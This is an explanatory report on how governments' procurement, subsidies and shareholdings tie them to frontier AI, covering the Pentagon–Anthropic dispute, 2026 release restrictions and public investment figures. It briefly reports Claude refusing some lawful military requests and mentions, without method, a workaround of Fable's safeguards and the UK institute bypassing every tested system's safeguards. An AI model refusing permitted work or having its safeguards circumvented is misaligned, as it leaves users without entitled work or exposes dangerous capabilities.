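The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps with little supervision. The CDAO also said it was providing models inside existing military data systems, such as the analytics platform Advana and the Maven Smart System. Models built into such systems are harder to replace than a separate chatbot, because other software may rely on what they produce.

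Civilian agencies got some models for almost nothing. Anthropic offered Claude to the US government for $1 in August 2025, according to Inc. Russia, and OpenAI made a similar offer that month. Such prices are a poor measure of how much an agency depends on a model. The companies probably hoped that officials would build their work around the products and later pay more for them.

Defence budgets can make spending on frontier models look larger than it is. For the 2026 budget year, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI, but most of that was for drones and other uncrewed vehicles.

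Other governments have made looser agreements. Britain signed non-binding memorandums with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025 to explore using their models in public services. Estonia arranged for secondary school pupils to use a version of ChatGPT, and the Emirati national oil company has agreed to use OpenAI's systems for drilling and production. Britain can withdraw from its memorandums without penalty, but an oil company that redesigns its operations around a model would find it harder to stop using it.

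### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US military was already using Claude on classified systems when its dispute with Anthropic began. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* relays a report that the military had used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI contractors to accept "all lawful uses" of their models. Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human involved.

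In February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. "We don't need it, we don't want it," he wrote in a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. Hegseth called the company a "supply chain risk", a label more often applied to foreign adversaries, and the Pentagon formally applied it in early March. Defence contractors then had to certify that they did not use Claude in their military work, according to Thubron's *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*.

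Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon relied on two laws, and the courts reached different results. PJ Media's opinion article *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains the difference. One law defines a supply chain risk mainly in terms of hostile or malicious conduct. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found that the Pentagon's use of this law against Anthropic was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026).

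The other law covers anyone who could deny, disrupt or manipulate the operation of the technology. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision under this law, two to one. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its restrictions.

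On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

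The September ruling does not stop other agencies from buying Claude, and the California court has blocked the broader ban. Even the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was reportedly using Anthropic's technology after the Pentagon blacklisted the company, according to a headline in Thubron's article on equity stakes.

### What the Pentagon wanted from its supplier

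The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on how it could use a model, which is different from wanting faster development. A training cap would not make Claude any more likely to refuse an order, so a government could fight a supplier over usage restrictions and still accept a limit on new training.

But the Pentagon's reasoning suggests which safety rules a military customer would oppose. PJ Media notes that Claude had refused some requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. Officials argued that commanders could not be sure Claude would perform a lawful task when they needed it. They might object for the same reason to an international agreement that required models to refuse certain military work.

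The dispute also suggests that the Pentagon can replace a single supplier fairly quickly. By mid-June it said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and would no longer be "single-threaded to one AI provider", according to Fortune (2026). That took less than four months. But the department had reason to play down its dependence while fighting Anthropic in court, and the remaining workflows may be the hardest to move.

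Switching suppliers would not help if an agreement withdrew every developer's frontier models.

### Who restricted Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6?

While the Pentagon was objecting to Anthropic's restrictions, the Commerce Department imposed its own. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, the department did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied.

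Mythos and Fable share the same underlying technology. Mythos is exceptionally good at exploiting weaknesses in software, and Fable has extra safeguards that make it suitable for the public. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Amazon had told the government about a way to get around Fable's safeguards and reach Mythos-level abilities. The risk intelligence firm RANE (2026) adds that the White House was reportedly worried about China gaining access. Anthropic said the workarounds were simple and that other public models had similar ones. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it also complained that the order did not specify the security concern.

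Amazon reported a problem with Anthropic's product even though it is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. Amazon may not have expected the government to react so strongly.

Less than two weeks later, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to initially release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

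| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Commerce Department | Two White House offices |
| Legal form | Binding export control order | Request |
| What they restricted | Access by foreign nationals | Early access by anyone without government approval |
| Reported reason | A way around Fable's safeguards, and fear of China's access | Security risks |
| How it ended | Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June | OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July |

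In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI said it was starting with a limited preview "at their request", but it objected to making the process permanent. The Information reports that Altman told staff that complying was the best way to get a wide release as soon as possible. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), he said after the release that OpenAI had made "many changes" following discussions with the administration. A White House official denied that the government had approved the release, saying OpenAI did not need permission.

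In Anthropic's case, the government used its power more openly. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reports that, in return for access to its own market, Anthropic agreed to look harder for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on security for future models. Commerce reserved the right to bring the licensing rules back.

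These cases show that buying a company's models does not prevent a government from restricting them. The GPT-5.6 request is the better example because OpenAI was still a military supplier and the lead tenant of Stargate, whereas the Pentagon was already replacing Claude when Commerce acted against Anthropic. OpenAI did get a gentler request than Anthropic, but perhaps because GPT-5.6 had not yet reached the public.

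Neither restriction stopped anyone from training a more capable model. Commerce let selected American organisations use Mythos again before it lifted the controls, and government-approved partners got GPT-5.6 first. A government that wants an advantage over its rivals might favour such restrictions, because companies can keep improving their models while foreign users have less access to them. The June restrictions are therefore poor evidence that a government customer would accept a training cap.

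Even restrictions on release met resistance within Trump's camp. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, warned that departing from a pro-innovation strategy would put the United States at risk in its race with other countries, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). He based his objection on competition and did not mention the government's own need for the models.

### When companies supply the government's scientists

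In the Genesis Mission, AI and chip companies give computing power to the government instead of selling it. Trump launched the programme in November 2025, under the Department of Energy, to use AI in scientific research. It connects the department's 17 national laboratories with companies and universities (Jamison, 2026, *The Genesis Mission*). In July 2026 the administration extended it to more than 15 federal agencies and announced a $5 billion federal commitment.

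On 8 October, eleven companies pledged a combined $2.4 billion in AI and computing resources to the Genesis Mission. Nvidia pledged $1 billion and AMD $500 million, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*. OpenAI pledged $200 million, and Google and Anthropic pledged $150 million each. Anthropic made its pledge less than eight months after Trump said the government did not want its technology.

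The companies pledged computing credits and software, not cash. The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms* notes that the White House did not explain how it valued them or over what period the companies would provide them. If the companies count credits at retail prices, providing them probably costs less than the headline figure.

Federal scientists may still come to depend on these gifts. FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* reports that large teams needed private partners to apply for a $293 million funding round. The Russian article *OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу Трампа* describes the companies as making up for cuts to federal research budgets. A laboratory that loses public money and gains donated computing time would have a reason to oppose anything that threatened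 the donor.

A training cap might leave companies with spare chips to lend to scientists. A cap on the number of chips would hurt scientists more, because their laboratories would compete with paying customers for the remaining chips.

The companies also expect something in return. Nilanjan Sengupta, an executive at the consultancy Thoughtworks, says in *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026) that companies invest first, "and then the revenue will flow". If he is right, today's gifts could lead the government to buy more from these companies and depend on them more. Other governments may also become involved. Japan has agreed to put $500 million into the programme over five years, matching the American contribution, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Mỹ công bố danh mục 278 dự án đầu tiên*.

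### How strong a stake is procurement?

The military contracts are tiny compared with the suppliers' revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. At that rate, about 26 hours of revenue equaled the $200 million ceiling of its two-year Pentagon contract. The contract would have mattered more in 2025, when $100 million, half the ceiling, would have been about 2% of Anthropic's $4.59 billion revenue. OpenAI's annualized revenue was already $13 billion in August 2025, so the same amount was less than 1% of it.

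Anthropic's government contracts together account for less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to listing documents reported in Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. The government therefore doesn't need to protect frontier development to keep its suppliers in business, and the suppliers could afford to lose its contracts. SpaceX, which owns xAI, is an exception, since it told investors that good relations with federal agencies were critical to its business.

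However, contract values are a poor guide to what the government itself would lose. An agency that pays $1 for a model might need months to replace it. The Pentagon's experience with Claude suggests that replacing one model is manageable, but no government has had to give up all frontier models.

Procurement therefore gives a government a fairly strong reason to oppose losing the models it already uses and a weaker reason to oppose a training cap. The military is the most likely exception, because its plans may depend on staying ahead of rivals, but it would fear those rivals even without the contracts. It would be better evidence that buying AI had changed a government's position if a ministry accepted a training cap and then opposed it after signing contracts or adopting budgets that assumed better models.

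A government could also use its purchasing power to enforce a limit. Anthropic estimates that its exclusion from military work has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, far more than the ceiling of its Pentagon contract. The exclusion covers contractors as well as the Pentagon, so a developer can lose many customers at once. A government that wanted a training cap could refuse to buy from any developer that exceeded it, and make its contractors do the same.

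## How large are the public commitments?

Governments' AI contracts with developers are much smaller than their chip subsidies and fund investments. Those larger sums are hard to compare because some cover one year and others a decade, and some of the money belongs to private companies.

### How the counting method changes the ranking

France's total depends most on whether private money counts. In February 2025 President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, more than 3.5% of annual gross domestic product (GDP). Nearly all of it was to come from companies and foreign funds, including €30–50 billion from the UAE. The government's own investment plan, France 2030, includes about €2.5 billion for AI, or less than 0.1% of GDP. The UAE's money may be public, but the UAE, not France, would lose it if a limit on frontier AI left the data centres empty.

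The total also depends on whether it counts what a government owns or what it pays in a year. The US government's stake in Intel was worth $27.1 billion on 1 December 2026, but a count of new spending that year would include only the instalments on the shares in escrow.

Loans, guarantees and shares aren't worth the same per dollar either. In an invented example, a government guarantees $10 billion of loans, borrowers have a 5% chance of default, and lenders would recover half their money. The expected cost to the government is $250 million, but if a limit on AI bankrupted every borrower, it would owe $5 billion. The usual accounting cost of a guarantee is therefore a poor guide to what a severe limit would cost.

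The size of India's commitment depends on whether chip subsidies count as AI spending. Its cabinet approved about ₹104 billion for the IndiaAI Mission in 2024, or about 0.03% of GDP. A separate programme for the chip industry is about seven times as large, and including it would raise the share to roughly 0.25%, above the American figure in the table below. Without chip subsidies, the American total would fall from $57 billion to the $5 billion for the Genesis Mission.

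Gaps in the data can also distort comparisons. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts American public spending on AI at about $20.4 billion between 2013 and 2024, more than five times Europe's $3.7 billion. But $15.9 billion of the American total was grants, for which Stanford HAI had no systematic European data. Excluding grants, the United States spent only about a quarter more than Europe. Even that comparison is inexact, because many of the European figures are maximum contract values, while the American ones are sums the government has bound itself to pay.

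The AI Index also misses most chip subsidies. It attributes about 5% of the AI-related grants it records for 2024, or roughly $270 million, to the Commerce Department, which runs the CHIPS Act programme. The department had awarded far more than that to Intel alone.

### Eleven governments compared

The table covers each government's main programme for AI and the chips it runs on. The figures for the last six countries are rounded, come from official budgets and plans, and exclude later additions. "Estimate" means the government has published no comparable total. The last column shows the whole sum as a share of approximate 2025 GDP.

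| Government | Main instruments | Public money | Period | Share of one year's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | CHIPS Act, Genesis Mission | $57 billion (estimate) | From 2022 | 0.2% |
| UAE | Mubadala's investments in AI and digitalisation | $12.9 billion (estimate) | 2025 | 2.3% |
| Saudi Arabia | State loans to Humain | $0.7 billion (estimate) | From 2026 | 0.05% |
| EU | Purchases of computing time, with matching national money | €2 billion ($2.3 billion) | First phase of gigafactories | 0.01% |
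| China | Third phase of the Big Fund | 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) (estimate) | From 2024 | 0.25% |
| United Kingdom | AI Opportunities Action Plan | £2 billion ($2.7 billion) | 2026–30 | 0.07% |
| France | AI spending in France 2030 | €2.5 billion ($2.9 billion) | From 2021 | 0.08% |
| Japan | Subsidies, shares, loans and guarantees for chips and AI | ¥10 trillion ($65 billion) | 2024–30 | 1.6% |
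| South Korea | AI spending in the national budget | 10 trillion won ($7 billion) | 2026 | 0.4% |
| India | IndiaAI Mission | ₹104 billion ($1.2 billion) | 2024–29 | 0.03% |
| Canada | Sovereign AI Compute Strategy | C$2 billion ($1.4 billion) | 2024–29 | 0.06% |

Japan has committed the most in dollars, and the UAE the most as a share of GDP. But Japan's programme is spread over seven budget years, so it costs a little over 0.2% of GDP a year, less than South Korea's. If China adopted its draft plan to spend 2 trillion yuan on data centres, it would lead in dollars by a wide margin, and its commitments would rise above 1.4% of GDP.

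The Gulf figures are the least reliable. Mubadala is only one Emirati fund, and its total includes digital businesses as well as AI. Stargate UAE's first gigawatt may cost $30 billion, but its partners have not published how they will split the cost. The Saudi figure excludes whatever the state has invested in Humain's shares, so it is almost certainly too low. The American figure already includes the money that the Commerce Department converted into Intel shares.

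### What the other programmes pay for

Japan's exposure is mostly to chipmaking. About ¥6 trillion of its programme is for subsidies and research, and the other ¥4 trillion is for shares, loans and guarantees. A large part supports Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 to make advanced chips in Hokkaido. Like the chipmakers in China's Big Fund, Rapidus would lose more from a cap on the number of chips than from a training cap. Japan's $33.3 billion for the Ohio gas plant would add about 0.8% of GDP to its total, though much of that is lending.

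South Korea plans to invest well beyond what its annual budget provides. Its National Growth Fund is meant to raise 150 trillion won over five years for AI, chips and other industries, about half of it from state-backed bonds and the rest from private investors. If AI investments failed, the state could still owe bondholders money.

Britain and Canada spend much of their AI infrastructure money on computers for researchers. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips and less than 1% of the capacity of the largest site in Epoch AI's series. Canada set aside up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers, C$700 million to help build commercial data centres and C$300 million to help smaller companies pay for compute. A training cap would leave most of these machines as useful as before.

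India mainly subsidises users. Private companies own the chips, and the government pays up to 40% of approved projects' computing bills. As with China's computing vouchers, lower demand would save the government money. France is more exposed to a fall in share prices because its public investment bank, Bpifrance, owns part of Mistral and said in 2025 that it would invest up to €10 billion in AI by 2029.

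### Public money beside company spending

The sums in the table total about $200 billion. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's count after their first-quarter results. At that rate they would spend $200 billion in about 100 days. The American, Chinese and Japanese programmes, which mostly support chipmaking, account for about $170 billion. The other eight programmes total roughly $31 billion, which the four companies would spend in about 16 days.

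Some of the $725 billion will pay for warehouses and other things unrelated to AI. But other companies are building data centres too, and Epoch AI estimates that global capital spending on AI is close to $1 trillion a year.

Ownership of AI supercomputers has accordingly shifted toward companies. Pilz and colleagues studied more than 500 AI supercomputers built between 2019 and 2025, as Human Progress reports, and found that companies owned about 40% of the computing power in 2019 and 80% in 2025. Epoch AI finds that public capacity grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, while private capacity grew by a factor of 2.7.

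A newer dataset from Epoch AI covers chips rather than supercomputers. It shows that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Governments therefore own less than 29%, and probably far less, because the remainder also includes Chinese companies, smaller cloud providers and developers such as xAI. These figures come from estimates of chip sales, so they don't continue the series that ended at 80%.

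Labels such as "sovereign AI" make the public share look larger than it is. Nvidia uses the term for projects that governments outside the United States support. These projects made up around 15% of its AI sales in 2025, but companies appear to own most of them, according to Epoch AI. In Epoch AI's data, "China" also means companies based in China, not the Chinese government.

Counting supercomputers gives a different ranking. Stanford HAI lists 85 public or partly public AI supercomputers in China, 44 in Europe and Central Asia, and 41 in North America. The Middle East and North Africa have only three, despite the Gulf's spending. The count does not reflect the size of each machine and leaves out planned sites. It also would not include a government's shares in Anthropic or OpenAI.

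### How much have sovereign wealth funds put into AI?

State-owned investors put $66 billion into AI and digitalisation in 2025, according to data from the research firm Global SWF reported in Gulf News' *Sovereign wealth funds pour $66 billion into AI*. Mubadala invested the most, at $12.9 billion, followed by Kuwait's fund at $6 billion and Qatar's at $4 billion.

In its annual summary, Global SWF (2026) gives a narrower figure for AI of $21 billion from these investors over six years. Even if they had invested all of it in 2025, it would be less than a third of the $66 billion. If Mubadala's investments had the same mix, at most about $4 billion of its total would count as AI, and the UAE's share of GDP in the table would fall from 2.3% to about 0.75%, behind Japan's.

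Other trackers disagree about the size of sovereign investment as a whole:

- Global SWF counts $278 billion in 562 deals in 2025, including deals by public pension funds.
- S&P Global's *Sovereign wealth fund private market deals soar, pension fund activity slows* (2026) gives $199.9 billion for 150 deals backed by sovereign wealth funds up to mid-December 2025.
- Invest in Spain (2026) publishes a count of 391 direct deals worth $404 billion, but over 18 months.

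A deal's full value can include other investors' money, so these totals don't measure what the funds stand to lose. A single purchase can also change a fund's ranking. Saudi Arabia's PIF was the biggest spender of 2025 in Global SWF's data, but it would have come twelfth without the takeover of the video game company Electronic Arts.

The destination of the money is clearer. Most of the $66 billion went to the United States and only about $4 billion to China, according to a PwC report described in VCCircle's *Public funds ploughing cash into AI will 'own' megatrends shaping economy*. Gulf funds invested a record $53.9 billion across all sectors in the first half of 2026, and Global SWF found that technology was the most popular sector. Semafor's *Gulf sovereign funds on track for record year* (2026) reports that nearly half of that total went to the United States, including investments in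 Anthropic and xAI. A limit imposed only by Washington would therefore affect many of these investments.

### Holdings that deal counts miss

Funds that follow a stock market index rarely appear in these counts, because they buy ordinary shares on an exchange. The largest example, Norway's oil fund, owned 1.28% of Nvidia at the end of June 2026, a stake worth $62 billion, according to The Standard. That was more than twice what the US government's Intel stake was worth in December, and more than a tenth of Norway's GDP.

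The fund also owns shares in the companies that hold most of the world's compute, though it has no right to use their chips. If it held 1.2% of each of the five largest owners, its proportionate share of their compute at the start of 2026 would have been about 128,000 H100-equivalents, more than the minimum for a large EU gigafactory.

A fall in technology shares would affect Norway's budget slowly. Technology made up 32.2% of the shares held by Norway's sovereign wealth fund in mid-2026, and shares made up 72.1% of the fund, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *The investments* (2026). If a limit on frontier AI halved the value of those technology shares, the fund would shrink by about 12%. Fortune (2026) reports that the government may withdraw up to 3% of the fund each year, which pays for about a quarter of government spending. Cutting those withdrawals by 12% would leave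 a gap of about 3% of the budget.

Norway also has reasons to worry less about its AI shares. The fund owns on average 1.5% of every listed company in the world, so it would benefit if a limit on frontier AI prevented damage to the wider economy. Its stake in Nvidia grew mainly because the market rose, not because a minister chose to back AI, so Norway is a useful test of whether a large holding changes the view of a government that has no wish to promote the industry. However, the fund could not easily sell its AI shares before a treaty, because it has to stay close to its benchmark index.

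Singapore's Temasek chooses its investments more actively. It had 6% of its S$518 billion portfolio in AI in 2026 and wants to raise that share to up to 15% within five years, according to The Standard's *Temasek targets big jump in AI investments* (2026). The 6% share is about S$31 billion, or 4% of Singapore's GDP. A 15% share would be S$78 billion if the portfolio stayed the same size. Temasek owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI.

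Temasek (2026) counts energy, data centres, chips, cloud services, AI models and applications in its AI exposure, but leaves out the exposure of its Singapore-based companies. Its stake of less than 1% in Nvidia was worth about $1.7 billion at the end of 2025 (Equibles, *Temasek Holdings (Private) Ltd*). That stake alone would therefore be a poor guide to how much Temasek might lose.

Singapore's other large fund, GIC, is harder to assess because it doesn't publish its total size. It co-led Anthropic's February 2026 funding round with the investment firm Coatue. Pension funds also add hidden exposure. In 2025, South Korea's National Pension Service owned about 7% each of Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, which together make most of the memory chips that AI processors need. Future pensioners would bear much of any loss, but voters might still blame the government.

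### When does the stake outweigh taxes and growth?

A government's direct holding matters by itself only if the government could lose a large amount on it compared with the tax revenue it would lose from a limit on frontier AI. The table below assumes that a limit halves the value of one holding or group of holdings and keeps GDP 1% lower than it would otherwise be. It also assumes that taxes equal 17% of GDP in the United States (federal taxes only), 10% in the UAE, 14% in Singapore and 42% in Norway.

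| Holding | Loss if its value halves | Tax lost per year | Years of lost tax that equal the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: Intel | $13.6 billion | $52 billion | 0.3 |
| UAE: MGX's Anthropic shares | At least $10 billion | $550 million | 18 or more |
| Singapore: Temasek's AI investments | $12 billion | $840 million | 14 |
| Norway: Nvidia | $31 billion | $2.3 billion | 14 |

The United States would lose more from three or four months of reduced tax revenue than from the fall in Intel's shares. Adding a 5% stake in OpenAI at its mid-2026 value would raise the loss on shares to about $35 billion, still less than a year of lost tax. But if GDP were only 0.1% lower, the government would lose about $5.2 billion of tax a year, and the Intel loss would equal nearly three years of that.

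The result is very different for the UAE, Singapore and Norway, which are small, rich states that invest abroad. In this example, each would lose far more as a shareholder than as a tax collector, even though outside investors would bear part of MGX's loss. Their stakes are large enough to matter by themselves. Kuwait and Qatar may belong in this group, since their 2025 investments in AI and digitalisation came to about 4% and 2% of GDP, but it is unclear how much of that went to AI.

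Saudi Arabia's known commitments are too small to put it in the same group. The commitments of the EU, Britain, France, India and Canada are smaller than the effect that a serious limit on frontier AI would probably have on their economies. Japan and South Korea have more at stake, but mainly if a limit reduces chip sales.

China's direct stake also looks small beside its tax base. The finance ministry's 60 billion yuan in the third Big Fund equals about one day of government revenue, although the draft data centre plan would add much more. Washington and Beijing would both have to agree to any effective limit on frontier AI, and taxes, growth and security matter more to both than the shares they own today.

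## What happens when one government both promotes and regulates an industry?

The US government's AI-related shares are small compared with its tax revenue, but they could affect policy if the officials who manage them also regulate the industry. The Commerce Department holds the government's Intel shares and helps American companies sell AI abroad. It also decides which chips they may export and tests frontier models.

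### The Commerce Department's conflicting jobs

| Job | Office | A decision that could bring it into conflict with another job |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholder | The office that ran the CHIPS Act grants | Whether to recommend tariffs that would help Intel against foreign chipmakers |
| Promoter | International Trade Administration | Which American AI products to support abroad |
| Licensor | Bureau of Industry and Security | Which foreign buyers may have advanced chips |
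| Tester | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Whether to publish a weakness in a model the department is promoting |

All four offices answer to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. CBS News reports that Democrats in Congress worry about the lack of safeguards to stop the government's shareholdings from influencing permits and other regulatory decisions.

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. When Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, he told it to test AI systems for national security risks, but also to defend American technology against foreign rules he considered burdensome. The officials who may be best placed to judge whether frontier AI needs a limit are therefore also instructed to resist such rules. He gave these instructions more than two months before the Commerce Department agreed to buy Intel shares, so the purchase is unlikely to explain them.

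### Promoting AI exports

In October 2025 the International Trade Administration launched the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data centre services, models and applications for foreign buyers. The Commerce Department evaluates the proposals in consultation with the secretaries of state, war and energy and the White House science office, according to its *The Department of Commerce Announces American AI Exports Program Implementation* (2025). Mondaq's *U.S. Launches "American AI Exports Program"* lists federal loans, loan guarantees, equity investment and insurance against political risk among the forms of support available.

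In November 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Commerce would soon name more than two dozen "national champions" under the programme, including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Besides financing, these companies could get faster decisions on export licences, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI*. EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia Among More Than Two Dozen AI* (2026) notes that a federal notice makes any export assistance conditional.

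The promise of faster licences creates the clearest conflict, because one Commerce office would help choose which companies to promote while another would have to speed up security checks on their exports. Officials had at least anticipated the problem. Abrams (2025), in *Department Of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*, notes that they asked companies how to make sure the packages complied with export controls.

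Export credit could also make later restrictions more expensive. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the Export-Import Bank, a federal agency that finances exports, guarantees a $2 billion loan to a foreign data centre that buys Nvidia chips. The Commerce Department later refuses to license replacement chips, and the data centre fails as a result. If the lenders recover half their money, the bank owes them the other $1 billion. Commerce would not pay for the loss, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would have to justify causing it.

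### Licensing chips for China

By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* reports that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon links to China's military. Nvidia said in November that it had made "limited shipments" and then stopped.

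Goel's *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms* reports that Commerce had eased its policy in January 2026, when it began to consider qualifying applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted that the department had conducted a serious security review before approving the licences.

The government's 25% cut of H200 sales gave it a reason to approve them, but share ownership cannot explain the approvals because Commerce owns no shares in Nvidia or AMD. Trade diplomacy may also have mattered. Hindustan Times relays a report that Lutnick had been reluctant to anger Beijing during trade negotiations. In an unusual public rebuke of Commerce, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department had wanted export controls on Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for possibly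 diverting Nvidia chips to China. He was frustrated that Commerce, which was in charge of the matter, had delayed them.

The US Commerce Department's decision to tighten its rules on 16 November 2026 shows that promoting sales is not its only concern. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* reports that foreign manufacturers such as Samsung and TSMC now need an American licence to make advanced chips for Chinese companies. The rules also restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million contract to rent Nvidia chips.

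The government's motives are still hard to establish. Samsung and TSMC compete with Intel to manufacture chips for other companies, so a rule that reduces their Chinese orders could help the government's investment in Intel. But the Republican chair of the House committee on China welcomed the rules on security grounds, and no published evidence suggests that Intel's share price influenced them. Wang (2026) reports in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting* that Lutnick has wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards. That discretion makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether his department's other responsibilities affected a decision.

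### Britain's technology ministry

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology also both promotes and tests AI. It tries to attract data centres, develops AI regulation and houses the AI Security Institute, which examines frontier models. The department renamed the institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, in February 2025, and on the same day announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services.

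The institute has still published findings that could embarrass AI companies. In December 2025 it reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. But it cannot block a release, and companies give it access voluntarily. The government promised in 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models but had published no bill by the end of 2025. Britain has no shareholding in AI comparable to the American stake in Intel, so its delay suggests that wanting to attract investment may be enough to make a government cautious about regulation.

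### Do regulators treat public owners more gently?

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) compared how well public and private facilities in the United States obeyed the same environmental laws. It covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the utilities.

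They used regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. Their models accounted for differences between states and years, past violations, regulators' earlier actions, and local income and unemployment. The models also accounted for facility size and, for utilities, water source.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
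|---|---|---|
| Breaking air rules | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious ("high-priority") air violations | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations at water utilities | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test water or report results properly | 29% more | Yes |
| Any punishment after an air violation | 1% less likely | No |
| A fine after an air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

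Each difference in air violations is only about one percentage point, though it looks larger in relative terms. The gap in fines is about five percentage points. When Konisky and Teodoro added every other type of large air polluter, public facilities still broke the rules more often, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. They think this is because the larger group was so varied.

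Konisky and Teodoro attribute the pattern to politics. A private company can often raise prices to pay for cleaner equipment, while a public manager may need elected officials to approve the increase. A fine on a public body also costs taxpayers money, and public bodies have allies who can help them escape regulation. For example, after the courts blocked its Tellico Dam under environmental law, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, persuaded Congress to exempt the project.

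The study is only indirect evidence about Commerce. Most of the public facilities belonged to local governments, while federal and state officials enforced the rules, so the regulators usually had no financial interest in the facilities. Intel is also still a profit-seeking company whose managers don't need elected officials to approve its prices. The finding about fines is more relevant because it suggests that officials may hesitate to punish an organisation when the public would bear the cost. The public would bear much less of the cost of a fine on Intel, since private shareholders own more than 90% of the company.

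### Agencies with more than one duty

Other studies examine whether regulation suffers when an agency has other duties. Carrigan's doctoral thesis, *Structured to Fail?* (2012; developed into a 2017 book of the same title), used White House ratings of 1,062 federal programmes from 2002 to 2008. It combined each agency's ratings into a score from 0 to 100 for how well the agency met its goals, giving larger programmes more weight.

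The 38 agencies that combined regulation with other work scored 47.9 on average, compared with 63.3 for the 11 that only regulated and 56.2 for the 95 that did no regulation. The gap between the mixed agencies and all the others remained at about nine points after Carrigan accounted for the agencies' funding and political leanings, and also when he compared agencies within the same department.

These results support separating the duties, but they don't show that mixed agencies sacrificed regulation to other goals. Their regulatory programmes scored 49.0, slightly above the 48.2 for their other programmes. An agency's second duty could also be giving grants or doing research, for example, rather than promoting the industry it regulated. The ratings are also flawed, because the Bush administration was judging its own agencies and gave higher marks to those with more conservative reputations.

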